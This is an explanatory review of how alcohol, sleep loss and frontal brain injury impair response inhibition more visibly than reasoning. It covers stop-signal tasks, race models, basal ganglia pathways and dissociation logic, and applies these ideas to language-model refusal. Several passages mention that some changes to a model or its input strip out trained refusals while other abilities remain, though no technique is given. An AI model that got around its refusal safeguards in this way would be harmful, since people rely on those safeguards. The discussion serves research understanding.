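# Loss of inhibitory control under alcohol, sleep loss and brain injury, and what it says about AI refusal

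## What inhibition and refusal are, and how each is measured

People often describe the effects of alcohol, lack of sleep and damage to the front of the brain in similar terms. Someone says or does things they would normally hold back, yet can still follow a conversation or work out a bill. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show a similar pattern. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, but certain changes to a model, or to the text it receives, remove that behaviour while leaving most of its other abilities in place. Why would restraint fail while reasoning holds, and does an explanation that applies to brains also apply to language models?

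Psychologists have two broad explanations for the human pattern. One is that inhibition has its own brain mechanism, which fails before reasoning does. The other is that no special mechanism is needed, because a general loss of control or attention shows first wherever a person has to overcome a strong habit. Much of the dispute is about measurement, because each laboratory test measures only part of what people ordinarily mean by "restraint" and "reasoning".

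### Response inhibition and its neighbours

Response inhibition means withholding or stopping an action that is already prepared or habitual. In psychology, the prepotent response is the one that habit or context makes strongest. In *Tired and out of control?*, Nieuwenhuys, Wadsley and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pedestrian who is about to cross a road, notices a car and does not step out.

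This definition specifies an outcome but not how the brain achieves it. Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, think inhibition is only an outcome. In their view, people never "use" inhibition but reach the goal of not responding by other means, such as preparing for the signal or concentrating on the screen. Werner and colleagues allow one possible exception, the stopping of motor commands, which is what the standard tasks measure.

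Resisting distraction is a related ability, usually tested with the Stroop task, in which an irrelevant feature of the display suggests the wrong answer. Riedel, Wolff and colleagues (2021), in *Acute alcohol does not impair attentional inhibition*, used a counting version. Participants saw between one and four copies of a digit and pressed a key for the number of copies. The display 333 is easy because the digit matches the count, but 33 is harder because the digit suggests three when the right answer is two. The interference score is the extra time or errors on displays where the digit and count differ.

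It is unclear how separate response inhibition and resistance to distractors are. Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, gave 220 adults several tasks of each kind and used statistics to identify what the tasks had in common. The two abilities were closely related, but neither was related to a third, keeping previously learned material from intruding on memory. Most researchers today still treat the two as distinct, and Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, cite later statistical studies and brain imaging that support this distinction.

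Laboratory tasks are even further from measuring restraint in social life. Wennerhold and Friese (2020), in *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate*, discuss five studies, with more than 2,600 participants in total, in which scores on the best-known self-control questionnaire had no meaningful relationship with performance on two laboratory tasks. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, found a similarly weak relationship across a much broader set of tasks and surveys. Wennerhold and Friese's explanation is that a questionnaire measures how someone typically behaves over many occasions, whereas a task measures something close to their best effort on one. A rise in keypress errors after three drinks is therefore weak evidence of how well the same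 person will hold back remarks at a party.

### The go/no-go and stop-signal tasks

In a go/no-go task, people respond to most signals and must withhold the response to a few. *Dopaminergic Therapy Increases Go Timeouts in the Go/No-Go Task*, a study of patients with Parkinson's disease, uses a typical set-up. A letter appears on a screen for up to 750 milliseconds (ms), and the participant presses the space bar as fast as possible for an X and does nothing for a K. After a blank screen of 400 to 800 ms, the next letter appears. Three quarters of the 256 letters are Xs, so pressing soon becomes the default, or prepotent, response. A press to a K is a false alarm, and someone who presses on 8 of the 64 Ks has a false-alarm rate of 12.5%.

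*Task-irrelevant odours affect both response inhibition and response readiness* explains that rarer no-go signals produce more false alarms and that a fast pace makes withholding a response harder. When the signals are slow and evenly mixed, participants have little habit of responding to overcome. The number of false alarms also means little without the number of missed go signals, since a participant who has fallen asleep makes no false alarms.

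In the stop-signal task, by contrast, the participant has already begun to respond when the instruction to stop arrives. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the recommended procedure. An arrow appears, and the participant presses the left or right key to match it. On a quarter of trials, a stop signal such as a pair of Xs replaces the arrow after a short interval, called the stop-signal delay, and the participant should not press. After each successful stop, the computer lengthens the delay, commonly by 50 ms, which makes the next stop harder. After each failure, it shortens the delay by the same amount, so the participant ends up failing on about half of the stop trials. Experimenters also tell participants not to wait for the signal, because waiting makes it easy to stop and spoils the measurement.

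Researchers usually treat go/no-go performance as a measure of restraining an action and stop-signal performance as a measure of cancelling one. Weber and colleagues note that scores on the two tasks correlate in large statistical studies, though the brain activity behind them overlaps only partly. A finding from one task may therefore not hold for the other.

### The race model

A successful stop can't be timed directly because the person presses no key. Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the ability to inhibit thought and action*, solved this problem by modeling the task as a race between two processes. The arrow starts a go process, and the later stop signal starts a stop process. The person responds only if the go process finishes first. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, describe go/no-go performance as the same kind of race, with the no-go signal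 starting the stop process.

From the race one can estimate the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), the time a person needs to cancel a response already under way. Suppose a participant fails on half of the stop trials, has a median response time of 450 ms on ordinary go trials, and has a mean stop-signal delay of 250 ms. Failures are the trials on which the go process beat the stop process. If the faster half of go responses escape and the slower half do not, the stop process must finish at the dividing line between them, 450 ms after the arrow. But it started only when the signal appeared, at 250 ms. So:

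SSRT = 450 ms − 250 ms = 200 ms

The dividing line moves with the failure rate. In an example from Verbruggen and colleagues, a participant completes 200 go trials and fails on 45% of stop trials, so the line falls at the 90th fastest go response. The mean delay is then subtracted from that response time. Go trials with no response count as the slowest possible response. Recordings from the finger muscles offer a rough check on the method. According to Weber and colleagues, muscle activity in healthy young adults begins to fall about 160 ms after the stop signal. This measure excludes the mechanical delay between muscle and button.

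*Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* distinguishes two of the assumptions behind the SSRT calculation. The first is that the go process runs in the same way whether or not a stop signal appears. The second is that, on any given trial, the speed of the go process does not predict the speed of the stop process. Researchers have reported violations of the first assumption, though they disagree about how common these are. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against calculating an SSRT when responses on failed stop trials are slower than ordinary go responses, or when a participant fails to stop on fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of stop trials.

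A different weakness probably matters more for drunk or exhausted participants. Sometimes the stop process never starts because the person did not take in the signal. The usual calculation cannot detect these lapses, so they lengthen the estimated SSRT. Weber and colleagues cite research on children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in which more detailed modelling attributed their poorer performance to lapses of attention, not to a slower stop process. A long SSRT after a sleepless night could have the same cause, which would favour general weakening over a specific failure of inhibition.

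### Reasoning, alcohol, sleep and the frontal lobes

Researchers usually measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, with matrix puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the participant works out the rule that links rows and columns and picks the piece that completes the grid. The score is the number of correct answers. Unlike in tests of inhibition, participants have seconds or minutes for each puzzle, and no practised response pulls them toward a wrong answer.

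A blood alcohol concentration of 80 mg% means 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, or 0.08%, the legal limit for drivers in most US states. In *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition*, Liu, Grasman and colleagues (2020) gave men 0.55 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight and women 0.45. For a 70-kilogram man, that is about 122 millilitres of vodka. Breath tests during the tasks averaged about half the driving limit. Because believing that one has been drinking can change behaviour, they also had a placebo group, whose alcohol-free drinks came in glasses with vodka sprayed on the rim, and a control group that drank tap water. The same dose produces different concentrations in different people, so Riedel and colleagues instead infused alcohol into a vein, brought the concentration to 80 mg% within 25 minutes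 and held it there during the test.

Total sleep deprivation means staying awake for at least one whole night, and partial deprivation means sleeping less than usual on one or more nights. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues compared the two in 24 people, who came to the laboratory on four nights at least a week apart. Each night they had the chance to sleep for 0, 2, 4 or 8 hours, and they took a stopping test the next morning.

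The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and in front of the areas that direct movement. Researchers have proposed that the circuit for stopping an action runs from frontal areas to the basal ganglia, cell groups deep in the brain that help control movement. Strokes, tumours and blows to the head can damage the prefrontal cortex, and the damage rarely follows the boundaries between brain areas.

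### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if "Sorry" has a logit of 12 and "Sure" a logit of 10, "Sorry" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come next.

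The network turns its input into logits through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular text are its activations. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed. Researchers can study refusal inside the network, in an activation pattern called the refusal direction, or at its output, in the logit gap between words that begin a refusal and words that begin compliance.

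Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. The resulting model continues text, so given a question about making a poison, it may produce an answer, more questions or an argument from a web forum, depending on what usually follows such a question in text of that kind.

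Further training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of requests with good replies. They also have people or other models compare pairs of replies, then adjust the weights to favour the preferred kind. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse some requests. It adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, and uses far less text than pretraining.

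To measure refusal, researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the share it declines. The crudest way to count is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This method wrongly counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and gibberish from a damaged model as compliance. Many studies therefore use a second model, or human readers, to judge whether the reply actually provides what was requested. Researchers also need to test harmless requests, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate, just as a participant who never responds in an inhibition test makes no false alarms.

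Researchers test general ability separately, using multiple-choice exams across school and university subjects, mathematical word problems with a single correct answer, and programming tasks that a computer can check by running the code. A model can answer an exam question largely from stored knowledge, while a word problem may take a dozen steps, any of which can go wrong. A claim that a model "kept its reasoning" therefore needs evidence from tests like the word problems.

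### What a claim of selective loss requires

A dissociation is a pattern in which one ability is impaired and another is spared. The simplest mistake is to infer one from a single score. At 80 mg%, Riedel and colleagues' participants slowed on both easy and conflicting displays, and the interference score did not change. Someone who looked only at the conflicting displays would have mistaken this general slowing for a loss of resistance to distraction.

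Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, warn that people may show a larger deficit on one task than another only because that task separates strong performers from weak ones better. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman made the point about reliability, the consistency of a test's scores. When people's abilities decline generally, the more reliable test shows the bigger drop. They proposed matching the tasks beforehand, in healthy people, on reliability and on the spread of difficulty.

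Inhibition tasks rarely meet that standard. Friedman and Miyake describe their reliability as generally poor, partly because many of the scores are differences between two conditions. Low reliability alone should make inhibition look less impaired than reasoning. But reliability is low partly because healthy people differ little on these tasks, and when people score alike, a shift that alcohol causes in everyone is easier to detect. The bias could go in either direction, so researchers have to check it with their own tasks.

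Differences in difficulty between the tasks are a harder problem to fix. Suppose a single brain system serves both tasks, and at half strength it can still solve matrix puzzles but cannot override a strong habit in a fifth of a second. The person would appear to have lost inhibition and kept their reasoning, even though only one system was impaired.

A double dissociation, which adds a case with the reverse pattern, is much harder to explain in this way. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of why the reverse case matters so much. Suppose that scores on two tasks, C and D, both depend on one process *p*, and that neither score ever falls when *p* rises.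 If C is higher in the second condition than in the first, *p* must have risen, but if D is lower, *p* must have fallen. Since *p* cannot have done both, no theory with a single process of this kind can explain the two results.

Studies of single patients usually diagnose a dissociation when the patient scores abnormally on one task and normally on another. Simulations in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* showed that healthy people often meet this criterion. Error rates were low under stricter criteria from the psychologists Crawford and Garthwaite, which also require the gap between the two scores to be unusual. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, cautions that two tasks may share nearly all of their mechanisms and still dissociate in both directions, so even a well-supported double dissociation does not establish two wholly separate systems.

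In networks, too, a double dissociation would require one change that removes refusals but spares reasoning, and another that damages reasoning while the model continues to refuse. Matching the tests is no easier in networks. A well-trained model may initially refuse 98% of harmful requests, and that rate can fall to zero, whereas its score on a four-option exam cannot fall much below the 25% expected from guessing. The refusal rate can therefore fall further than the exam score even if both abilities are equally damaged.

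## The view that inhibition is a separate mechanism that fails first

Doctors in the mid-nineteenth century commonly classed alcohol as a stimulant, since people who drink become flushed, talkative and excitable. Francis Anstie, a London physician, disagreed in *Stimulants and narcotics, their mutual relations* (1864). He thought the excitement was an early stage of paralysis, in which alcohol weakened the higher functions that normally keep speech and conduct in check while the rest of the mind carried on without them.

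The Spectator, reviewing the book in June 1864, was inclined to agree that doctors had taken their idea of stimulation from medieval writers who meant something else by it. Anstie held that even a faster or more forceful heartbeat was more often a sign of depression than of stimulation. He accepted that drugs can stimulate, and that a small dose of opium might correct some deficient action in the body and so count as a stimulant, while a larger one brought on sleep or coma. The book also covered ether and chloroform, which were useful comparisons with alcohol because patients who inhaled them often shouted and struggled before they lost consciousness.

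### Dissolution and release

Twenty years later, the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson offered a reason why the higher functions should go first. In *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (1884), he described the nervous system as a series of levels. The lowest, in the spinal cord and brainstem, runs breathing and simple reflexes. The middle level includes the areas of the cortex that direct movement. The highest, at the front of the brain, makes the most complex and voluntary behaviour possible. Higher levels evolved later and are less firmly organised, by which Jackson meant that their connections are less fixed and they work less automatically. A tactful reply, for example, takes fresh effort every time, unlike breathing, which needs no thought and hardly varies.

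Jackson called the reverse of this development dissolution. When a disease or drug affects the whole nervous system, the least organised functions fail first and the most organised last. Alcohol was one of his examples. It impairs judgement early and breathing last, which is why most people who get very drunk survive. Some AI researchers now apply a similar idea to language models, describing refusal as a thin layer that training adds last.

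Jackson also distinguished negative symptoms, the abilities a patient has lost, from positive symptoms, the things a patient does that they did not do before. After a stroke in the motor cortex, a patient may be unable to move an arm at will, which is a negative symptom. The arm's muscles may also become stiff and its reflexes exaggerated, which are positive symptoms. Dead tissue cannot produce stiffness, so Jackson attributed it to the healthy lower centres, which no longer had a higher level holding them back. Jackson compared this to a country that suddenly loses its government. The country loses the services of the people who governed it and also suffers disorder among those they used to control.

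On Jackson's view, if a drunk guest insults the host, alcohol has caused only the lapse of judgement, and the insult comes from the parts of the brain that still work. Jackson expected positive symptoms, such as the insult, to vary with the person, the circumstances, and the depth and speed of the dissolution. This would explain why drink makes one person quarrelsome and another sentimental.

The sociologist Robin Room drew a different conclusion from the same variety in drunken behaviour. In the introduction to *Alcohol and Disinhibition* (1983), a conference volume he edited with Collins, he pointed to growing evidence that people's behaviour when drunk depends largely on their culture and situation, and called the usual remark about alcohol depressing the "higher centers" pseudo-scientific. Jackson's theory can accommodate that evidence, but it can't be refuted by how drunk people behave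 if any behaviour can count as release. Laboratory stopping tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter specifies in advance which response should occur if inhibition fails.

Jackson's account also doesn't explain why someone might lose restraint but keep their reasoning. His highest level supports both, so dissolution should damage both. To account for this, a follower of Jackson has to add either that restraint is less firmly organised than reasoning or that it has its own mechanism.

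### A circuit for stopping

In *Inhibition and the right inferior frontal cortex* (2004), the neuroscientists Adam Aron, Trevor Robbins and Russell Poldrack proposed that inhibition is a separate mechanism and the particular job of this region, which lies low on the outer side of the right frontal lobe. They relied partly on patients in whom damage there was associated with slower stopping. Ten years later they described the region as a brake, which the brain can apply fully to cancel an action or partly to pause it. The brake is supposed to work through the subthalamic nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the basal ganglia.

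The basal ganglia restrain movement by default. Their output structure, the internal globus pallidus, steadily inhibits the thalamus, which would otherwise excite the motor cortex. To start a keypress, the cortex activates the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, and the striatum inhibits the internal globus pallidus. The thalamus can then excite the motor cortex, and the finger moves. Neuroscientists call this route the direct pathway.

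To cancel the keypress, the brain has to turn the output station back on in time. Nikolaou, Critchley and Duka (2013), in *Alcohol Affects Neuronal Substrates of Response Inhibition but Not of Perceptual Processing*, describe two routes that could do this. The shorter one is the hyperdirect pathway:

cortex → subthalamic nucleus → internal globus pallidus → thalamus → motor cortex

Once the person detects the stop signal, the right inferior frontal cortex sends a command to the subthalamic nucleus. The command may also come from the pre-supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe near the top. The subthalamic nucleus excites the internal globus pallidus, which inhibits the thalamus, so the motor cortex loses the input it needs to complete the movement. This route is fast because it skips the striatum.

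The indirect pathway has an extra stage:

cortex → striatum → external globus pallidus → internal globus pallidus → thalamus → motor cortex

In the indirect pathway, the cortex excites striatal cells other than those that start movements. These cells inhibit the external globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the internal globus pallidus. The internal globus pallidus therefore becomes more active and suppresses the thalamus, as in the hyperdirect pathway.

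The routes also differ in what they stop. Signals from the subthalamic nucleus spread widely through the internal globus pallidus, so the hyperdirect pathway suppresses movement in general. A pedestrian at the kerb needs this global stopping. The indirect pathway is slower but can suppress one movement and leave others alone. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues give the example of a driver who begins to change lanes, sees a car in the blind spot and has to stop turning the wheel while continuing to drive.

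Their experiment tested both kinds of stopping. Two bars rose on a screen, reaching a line after 800 ms, and participants lifted both index fingers to stop them there. On some trials both bars halted early, and participants had to keep both fingers still. On others only one bar halted early, and they had to keep one finger still while lifting the other. In tasks like this, the finger that should move usually moves late, probably because the brain first stops everything and then restarts the intended movement. If so, selective stopping often uses the global brake too.

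The role of the right inferior frontal cortex is less certain than the pathways below it. Nikolaou and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the region also responded to rare, conspicuous signals and when people shifted attention between cues. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area was more closely tied to stopping itself. If the right inferior frontal cortex mainly helps people notice changes, damage to it could slow stopping without affecting the stopping mechanism itself.

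### Alcohol and the balance between going and stopping

The psychologists Mark Fillmore and Muriel Vogel-Sprott applied the idea of separate processes to alcohol in *An alcohol model of impaired inhibitory control and its treatment in humans* (1999). In their theory, behaviour depends on a balance between activation, which produces responses, and inhibition, which holds them back, and a moderate dose of alcohol weakens inhibition more than activation. A drinker should therefore respond about as quickly as usual but more often fail to stop, and they looked for this pattern in their experiments. Their claim is narrower than Anstie's or Jackson's because it concerns only two processes that a stopping task can measure, not the higher functions in general.

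The race model shows why they compare inhibition with activation. In the earlier example, the median go response came at 450 ms, the stop signal came at 250 ms and the SSRT was 200 ms, so half the responses escaped. If alcohol slows both processes by 15%, the median go response comes at about 518 ms and the stop process finishes at 480 ms, so fewer than half escape. If alcohol slows only the stop process, it still finishes at 480 ms, but the median go response stays at 450 ms, so more than half escape.

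Someone whose ordinary responses and stopping slow by the same proportion gets better at stopping when the signal comes at a fixed delay. A drinker who stops less often must therefore have some impairment other than even slowing. The SSRT alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because it rises from 200 to 230 ms in both. A longer SSRT supports Fillmore and Vogel-Sprott only if ordinary responses have not slowed in proportion.

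### Why the circuit might be fragile

A separate stopping mechanism need not be a weak one, so anyone who holds this view must also explain why it would fail before others. One possible reason is that stopping has to happen quickly. A stop command has about a fifth of a second to take effect, and there is no second attempt. Someone who loses concentration for half a second during a matrix puzzle can look again, but a lapse that long exceeds the time available to cancel a keypress. This would make stopping especially sensitive to fatigue. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues note that sleep loss is thought to make arousal unstable, so that the balance keeps shifting between brain networks engaged in the task and those that are not.

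There are also more ways to reason than to stop an action quickly. A person can solve a puzzle by picturing the missing shape, putting the rule into words or ruling out wrong answers, and someone who loses one method may manage with another. Fast stop commands all have to pass through the subthalamic nucleus, which is about the size of a small bean, and the only other route is slower. A small injury on the fast route could therefore ruin rapid stopping while leaving most of the cortex intact.

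The argument is harder to make with drugs. Alcohol spreads through the whole brain within minutes. In their chapter of *Alcohol and Disinhibition*, Woods and Mansfield report that as much as 90% of the alcohol in the blood crosses into the brain on a single pass through its capillaries. They knew of no evidence that cells in the cortex were more sensitive to alcohol than cells elsewhere, but they thought some networks might be more vulnerable because of how they are connected. Alcohol can weaken the signal at each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, and these small losses may add up in a network with many synapses in a row. If a dose cut the signal by 5% at every synapse, 90% would remain after two synapses but only 36% after twenty.

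This reasoning does not favour the hyperdirect pathway as the weak point, because that pathway has fewer synapses than the indirect one and presumably far fewer than whatever chain of activity solves a matrix puzzle. Woods and Mansfield themselves proposed the reticular activating system, a mesh of short nerve cells in the brainstem that keeps the cortex alert. If they were right, alertness would suffer first, and poor stopping would be one of several consequences. Researchers have since identified specific receptors that alcohol acts on, and the stopping circuit might depend on these more than other circuits do. In that case its weakness would be chemical and have little to do with its speed or lack of alternatives.

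The evidence from sleep loss also does not suggest that the fast route is the weak point. After a night with no sleep or only two hours of it, Nieuwenhuys and colleagues' participants were slower to stop one finger while moving the other, a more complicated kind of stopping that takes longer and demands more attention. They were not measurably slower to stop both fingers, the task that should depend most on the hyperdirect pathway.

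### What the view predicts

If inhibition fails first, some dose of alcohol or amount of lost sleep should make people give more false alarms or stop more slowly while they still solve as many puzzles as before. On well-matched tests, reasoning should decline only at higher doses or after longer periods awake.

Animal experiments gave early support for part of this. In the studies that Woods and Mansfield review, animals had reasons both to make a response and to withhold it, for example because the experimenters had punished it. Alcohol weakened the tendency to withhold the response at doses that had little or no effect on behaviour without such a conflict. Woods and Mansfield caution that low doses can also make animals more active in general, so a rise in suppressed behaviour counts as disinhibition only if other behaviour does not rise with it. The experiments compared inhibited with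 uninhibited responses, but did not compare inhibition with reasoning.

The view also predicts that stopping will get worse even when a person's other responses have not slowed. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this by giving 39 social drinkers a placebo, or 0.4 or 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, and then scanning their brains during a stopping task. The stop signal was a green arrow turning red. In a control version, participants saw the same displays but were told to press even when the arrow changed colour. Alcohol lengthened the SSRT but did not affect other aspects of performance on the stopping task, or performance on the control version. It also did not change the brain's response to the rare red arrows themselves, so participants probably still saw them.

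That is close to what Fillmore and Vogel-Sprott's theory requires, although the participants took no reasoning test while drunk. The scans are harder to reconcile with the idea that alcohol selectively affects one circuit. Even the lower dose changed activity in prefrontal, temporal, visual and motor areas of the cortex. Changes in the globus pallidus and thalamus, where the proposed stop command takes effect, appeared only at the higher dose.

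The third prediction is that an injury confined to the right inferior frontal cortex, the subthalamic nucleus or the connection between them should impair stopping in someone who is sober and rested, but leave their puzzle scores about the same. Some patients with damage elsewhere should reason poorly but stop normally. If patients who stop poorly reason just as poorly on well-matched tests, there is little reason to think inhibition has its own mechanism.

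## The view that general weakening or narrowed attention is enough

In the best-known version of the Stroop task, the word RED appears in blue ink and participants must name the ink colour. They answer more slowly than when word and ink agree, and sometimes say "red", because adults have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) built a small neural network that answers correctly and shows the same delays, although no part of it is dedicated to inhibiting words. Answering "blue" may therefore not require a separate inhibitory process, even though it seems natural to say that the person has inhibited the word.

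### Restraint as the result of a competition

The network has one pathway for words and another for ink colours. Both lead to the same output units, one for each possible answer, and the network responds when the evidence for one answer is far enough ahead. Cohen and colleagues trained it ten times as often on reading as on colour naming, so the connections in the word pathway became stronger. With only these parts, the network would answer "red" to the word RED in blue ink, whatever the task.

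Two more units represent the instructions "read the word" and "name the colour". Whichever is active supplies the control signal, which is activity that represents the current goal and favours the right response over the habitual one. It works by making one pathway more sensitive. The activity of a unit in the pathway depends on its total input *x*:

activity = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

At rest, these units have an input of about −4 and an activity of 0.018, which a little extra input hardly changes. The colour instruction adds 4 to the input of units in the colour pathway, bringing it to 0. At that level, the same extra input changes their activity about 14 times as much, enough for the colour pathway to determine the answer despite its weaker connections. The word pathway stays at rest, but some of its activity still reaches the output and slows the answer.

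Suppose alcohol or an injury halves the effect of the instruction, so that it adds 2 instead of 4. The colour pathway is then only about six times as sensitive as it was at rest, and the word is much more likely to determine the response. Reading suffers less because its strong connections depend little on the instruction. Weakening the signal that serves both tasks therefore mostly harms the task that goes against habit.

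Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function*, proposed that the prefrontal cortex supplies this signal in the brain. They argued that it maintains patterns of activity representing goals and the means to achieve them. These patterns bias the pathways elsewhere in the brain that link perception to action. A guest who wants to stay on good terms with the host has a goal that favours a polite reply. If drink weakens the activity representing that goal, an insult may become the stronger response. This explanation requires only two competing responses and less support for one of them, whereas Jackson would have said that the insult escaped from a higher level that normally holds it down.

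Reasoning needs the signal too, because solving a matrix puzzle requires keeping a goal and some rules in mind. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) found a correlation of 0.57 between fluid intelligence and success at following newly learned rules. Supporters of the general-weakening view therefore can't claim that reasoning is undamaged, only that the damage is harder to see in reasoning.

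In *Graded Representations in Behavioral Dissociations* (2001), the psychologist Yuko Munakata explained how that could happen. A weak representation of a rule may be enough when nothing competes with it, but too weak to overcome a habit. Three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour tend to keep doing so when an adult tells them to switch to shape, yet many of them can say where the trucks go in the shape game. That question mentions only a shape, while a card with a red truck on it also shows the colour they are used to sorting by, so a correct answer need not mean that they know the rule and only lack the inhibition to follow it. When Munakata and Yerys (2001) asked where the *red* trucks go in the shape game, the children did about as badly as they did with the cards.

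Stopping a keypress is harder to explain as a competition, because a stop signal calls for no other response that could win. The brain may instead withdraw its support for the keypress. Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) compared two models of how monkeys cancel an eye movement. In one, a stop unit inhibits the movement directly, and in the other, the stop signal cuts off the input that drives it. Both models matched the monkeys' behaviour equally well, but the second more closely matched some of the recordings from their nerve cells. Munakata and colleagues (2011), in *A Unified Framework for Inhibitory Control*, kept a role for the subthalamic nucleus in stopping all movement at once, but argued that the prefrontal cortex contributes the goal, as in any other task.

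### A challenge to the stopping area

Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, tested whether the right inferior frontal cortex stops actions or only notices important signals. They kept the displays of a stop-signal task the same and changed what the signal meant. In one condition participants had to withhold a response to the signal, in another they had to make one, and in a third they did nothing an observer could see. The region became active in all three.

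This is stronger evidence than earlier findings that the region responds to conspicuous events, because here the events were identical. But it isn't conclusive, because a scan averages over many nerve cells, so one group of cells in the region could detect signals while nearby cells stop movements. Aron and colleagues continued to defend a specific braking function after Hampshire and Sharp extended the challenge in 2015. Patients with damage to the region offer a better test. If the region mainly detects important signals, these patients should be slow whenever an unexpected signal calls for a change of plan, including an extra keypress. If the damage only impairs a brake, they should be slow to stop but quick to add the keypress.

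### Why overruling a habit has a cost

Competition models take it for granted that people have habits which they sometimes need to overrule. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, offer a reason. Simple default behaviour carries over to new situations, so an agent that stays close to a simple default learns new tasks faster. Their model, minimum description length control (MDL-C), contains two networks. One learns a default policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, and the other can overrule it. Training adjusts both to make this quantity as large as possible:

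expected reward − λ × [complexity of default + departure from default]

The number λ sets how heavily the two costs count against reward. To keep the default simple, Moskovitz and colleagues put noise on the connections of the default network and made it costly to keep that noise low, so the network could store only a little information. They measured departure from the default with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

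departure = Σ*ₐ* π(*a*) log₂ [π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)]

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and π₀(*a*) is the probability under the default. Suppose the default gives "red" a probability of 90% and "blue" 10%. If the correct answer is "red" and the agent says it 95% of the time, the departure is about 0.02 bits. If the correct answer is "blue" and the agent says it 95% of the time, the departure is about 2.9 bits. The error rate is 5% in both cases, but the departure is over a hundred times larger when the agent has to go against its default.

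Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model to go to one of two goals, indicated by a cue. One goal came up more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue, and when the researchers removed the control network, the model headed for the more frequent goal whatever the cue showed. They compare this with patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who, when they failed to reach a new destination, often ended up at a familiar one. Frequent reminders of the goal helped those patients, but a warning that did not mention the goal did not.

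In a Stroop task, the model departed furthest from its default when it had to name the colour of a conflicting word, and its response times followed the same pattern. Like people, it also chose sets of trials with fewer conflicts more often. The two networks had the same inputs and number of units and were trained together, so the division between habit and control came from the penalties alone.

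A simulation that reproduces known findings shows that a mechanism could work, but brains may work differently. MDL-C also separates familiar from unfamiliar behaviour, and restraint and new reasoning both fall in the unfamiliar group. Removing the control network would presumably ruin performance on an unfamiliar puzzle as well as restraint. Someone who loses restraint but can still solve new puzzles must have kept enough of the control signal to solve them, but too little to overcome the habit.

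### How one loss can look selective

Some simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on that difference. Let the margin *m* be the average amount by which support for the right response exceeds support for its strongest rival. Support varies from moment to moment, and σ, the noise, is the standard deviation of that variation. An error occurs whenever the variation wipes out the margin. If the variation follows a normal distribution:

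probability of error = Φ(−*m*/σ)

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Withholding a habitual keypress might have a margin of 1, because the habit cancels most of the support for withholding it. One step in a matrix puzzle, with no habit against it, might have a margin of 3. If the puzzle takes 20 steps with independent chances of error, the probability of failing it is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, where *p* is the probability of an error on one step.

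| Probability of error | Normal state | Noise raised from 1 to 1.5 | Control signal cut from 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a habitual keypress | 15.9% | 25.2% | 50% |
| One reasoning step | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Puzzle of 20 steps | 2.7% | 37% | 37% |

The extra noise raises errors in withholding the keypress by 9 percentage points and errors on a single reasoning step by only 2, so inhibition seems to suffer more. But errors in withholding become 1.6 times as common, while reasoning errors become 17 times as common. Failures on the whole puzzle rise by 34 points, far more than errors in withholding. Depending on the measure they used, one researcher could report a loss of inhibition and another a loss of reasoning from the same disturbance.

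The last column keeps the noise at 1 and weakens the control signal from 3 to 2. The margin for withholding is the control signal minus the strength of the habit, which is 2, so it falls from 1 to 0. A reasoning step has no habit to subtract, so its margin falls from 3 to 2. Both margins shrink by the same amount, but the result can look like a collapse of inhibition with reasoning intact, because the person now presses on half of the no-go trials and makes a mistake on only one reasoning step in 44. Over a 20-step puzzle, failures rise by 34 percentage points, the same increase as in failures to withhold.

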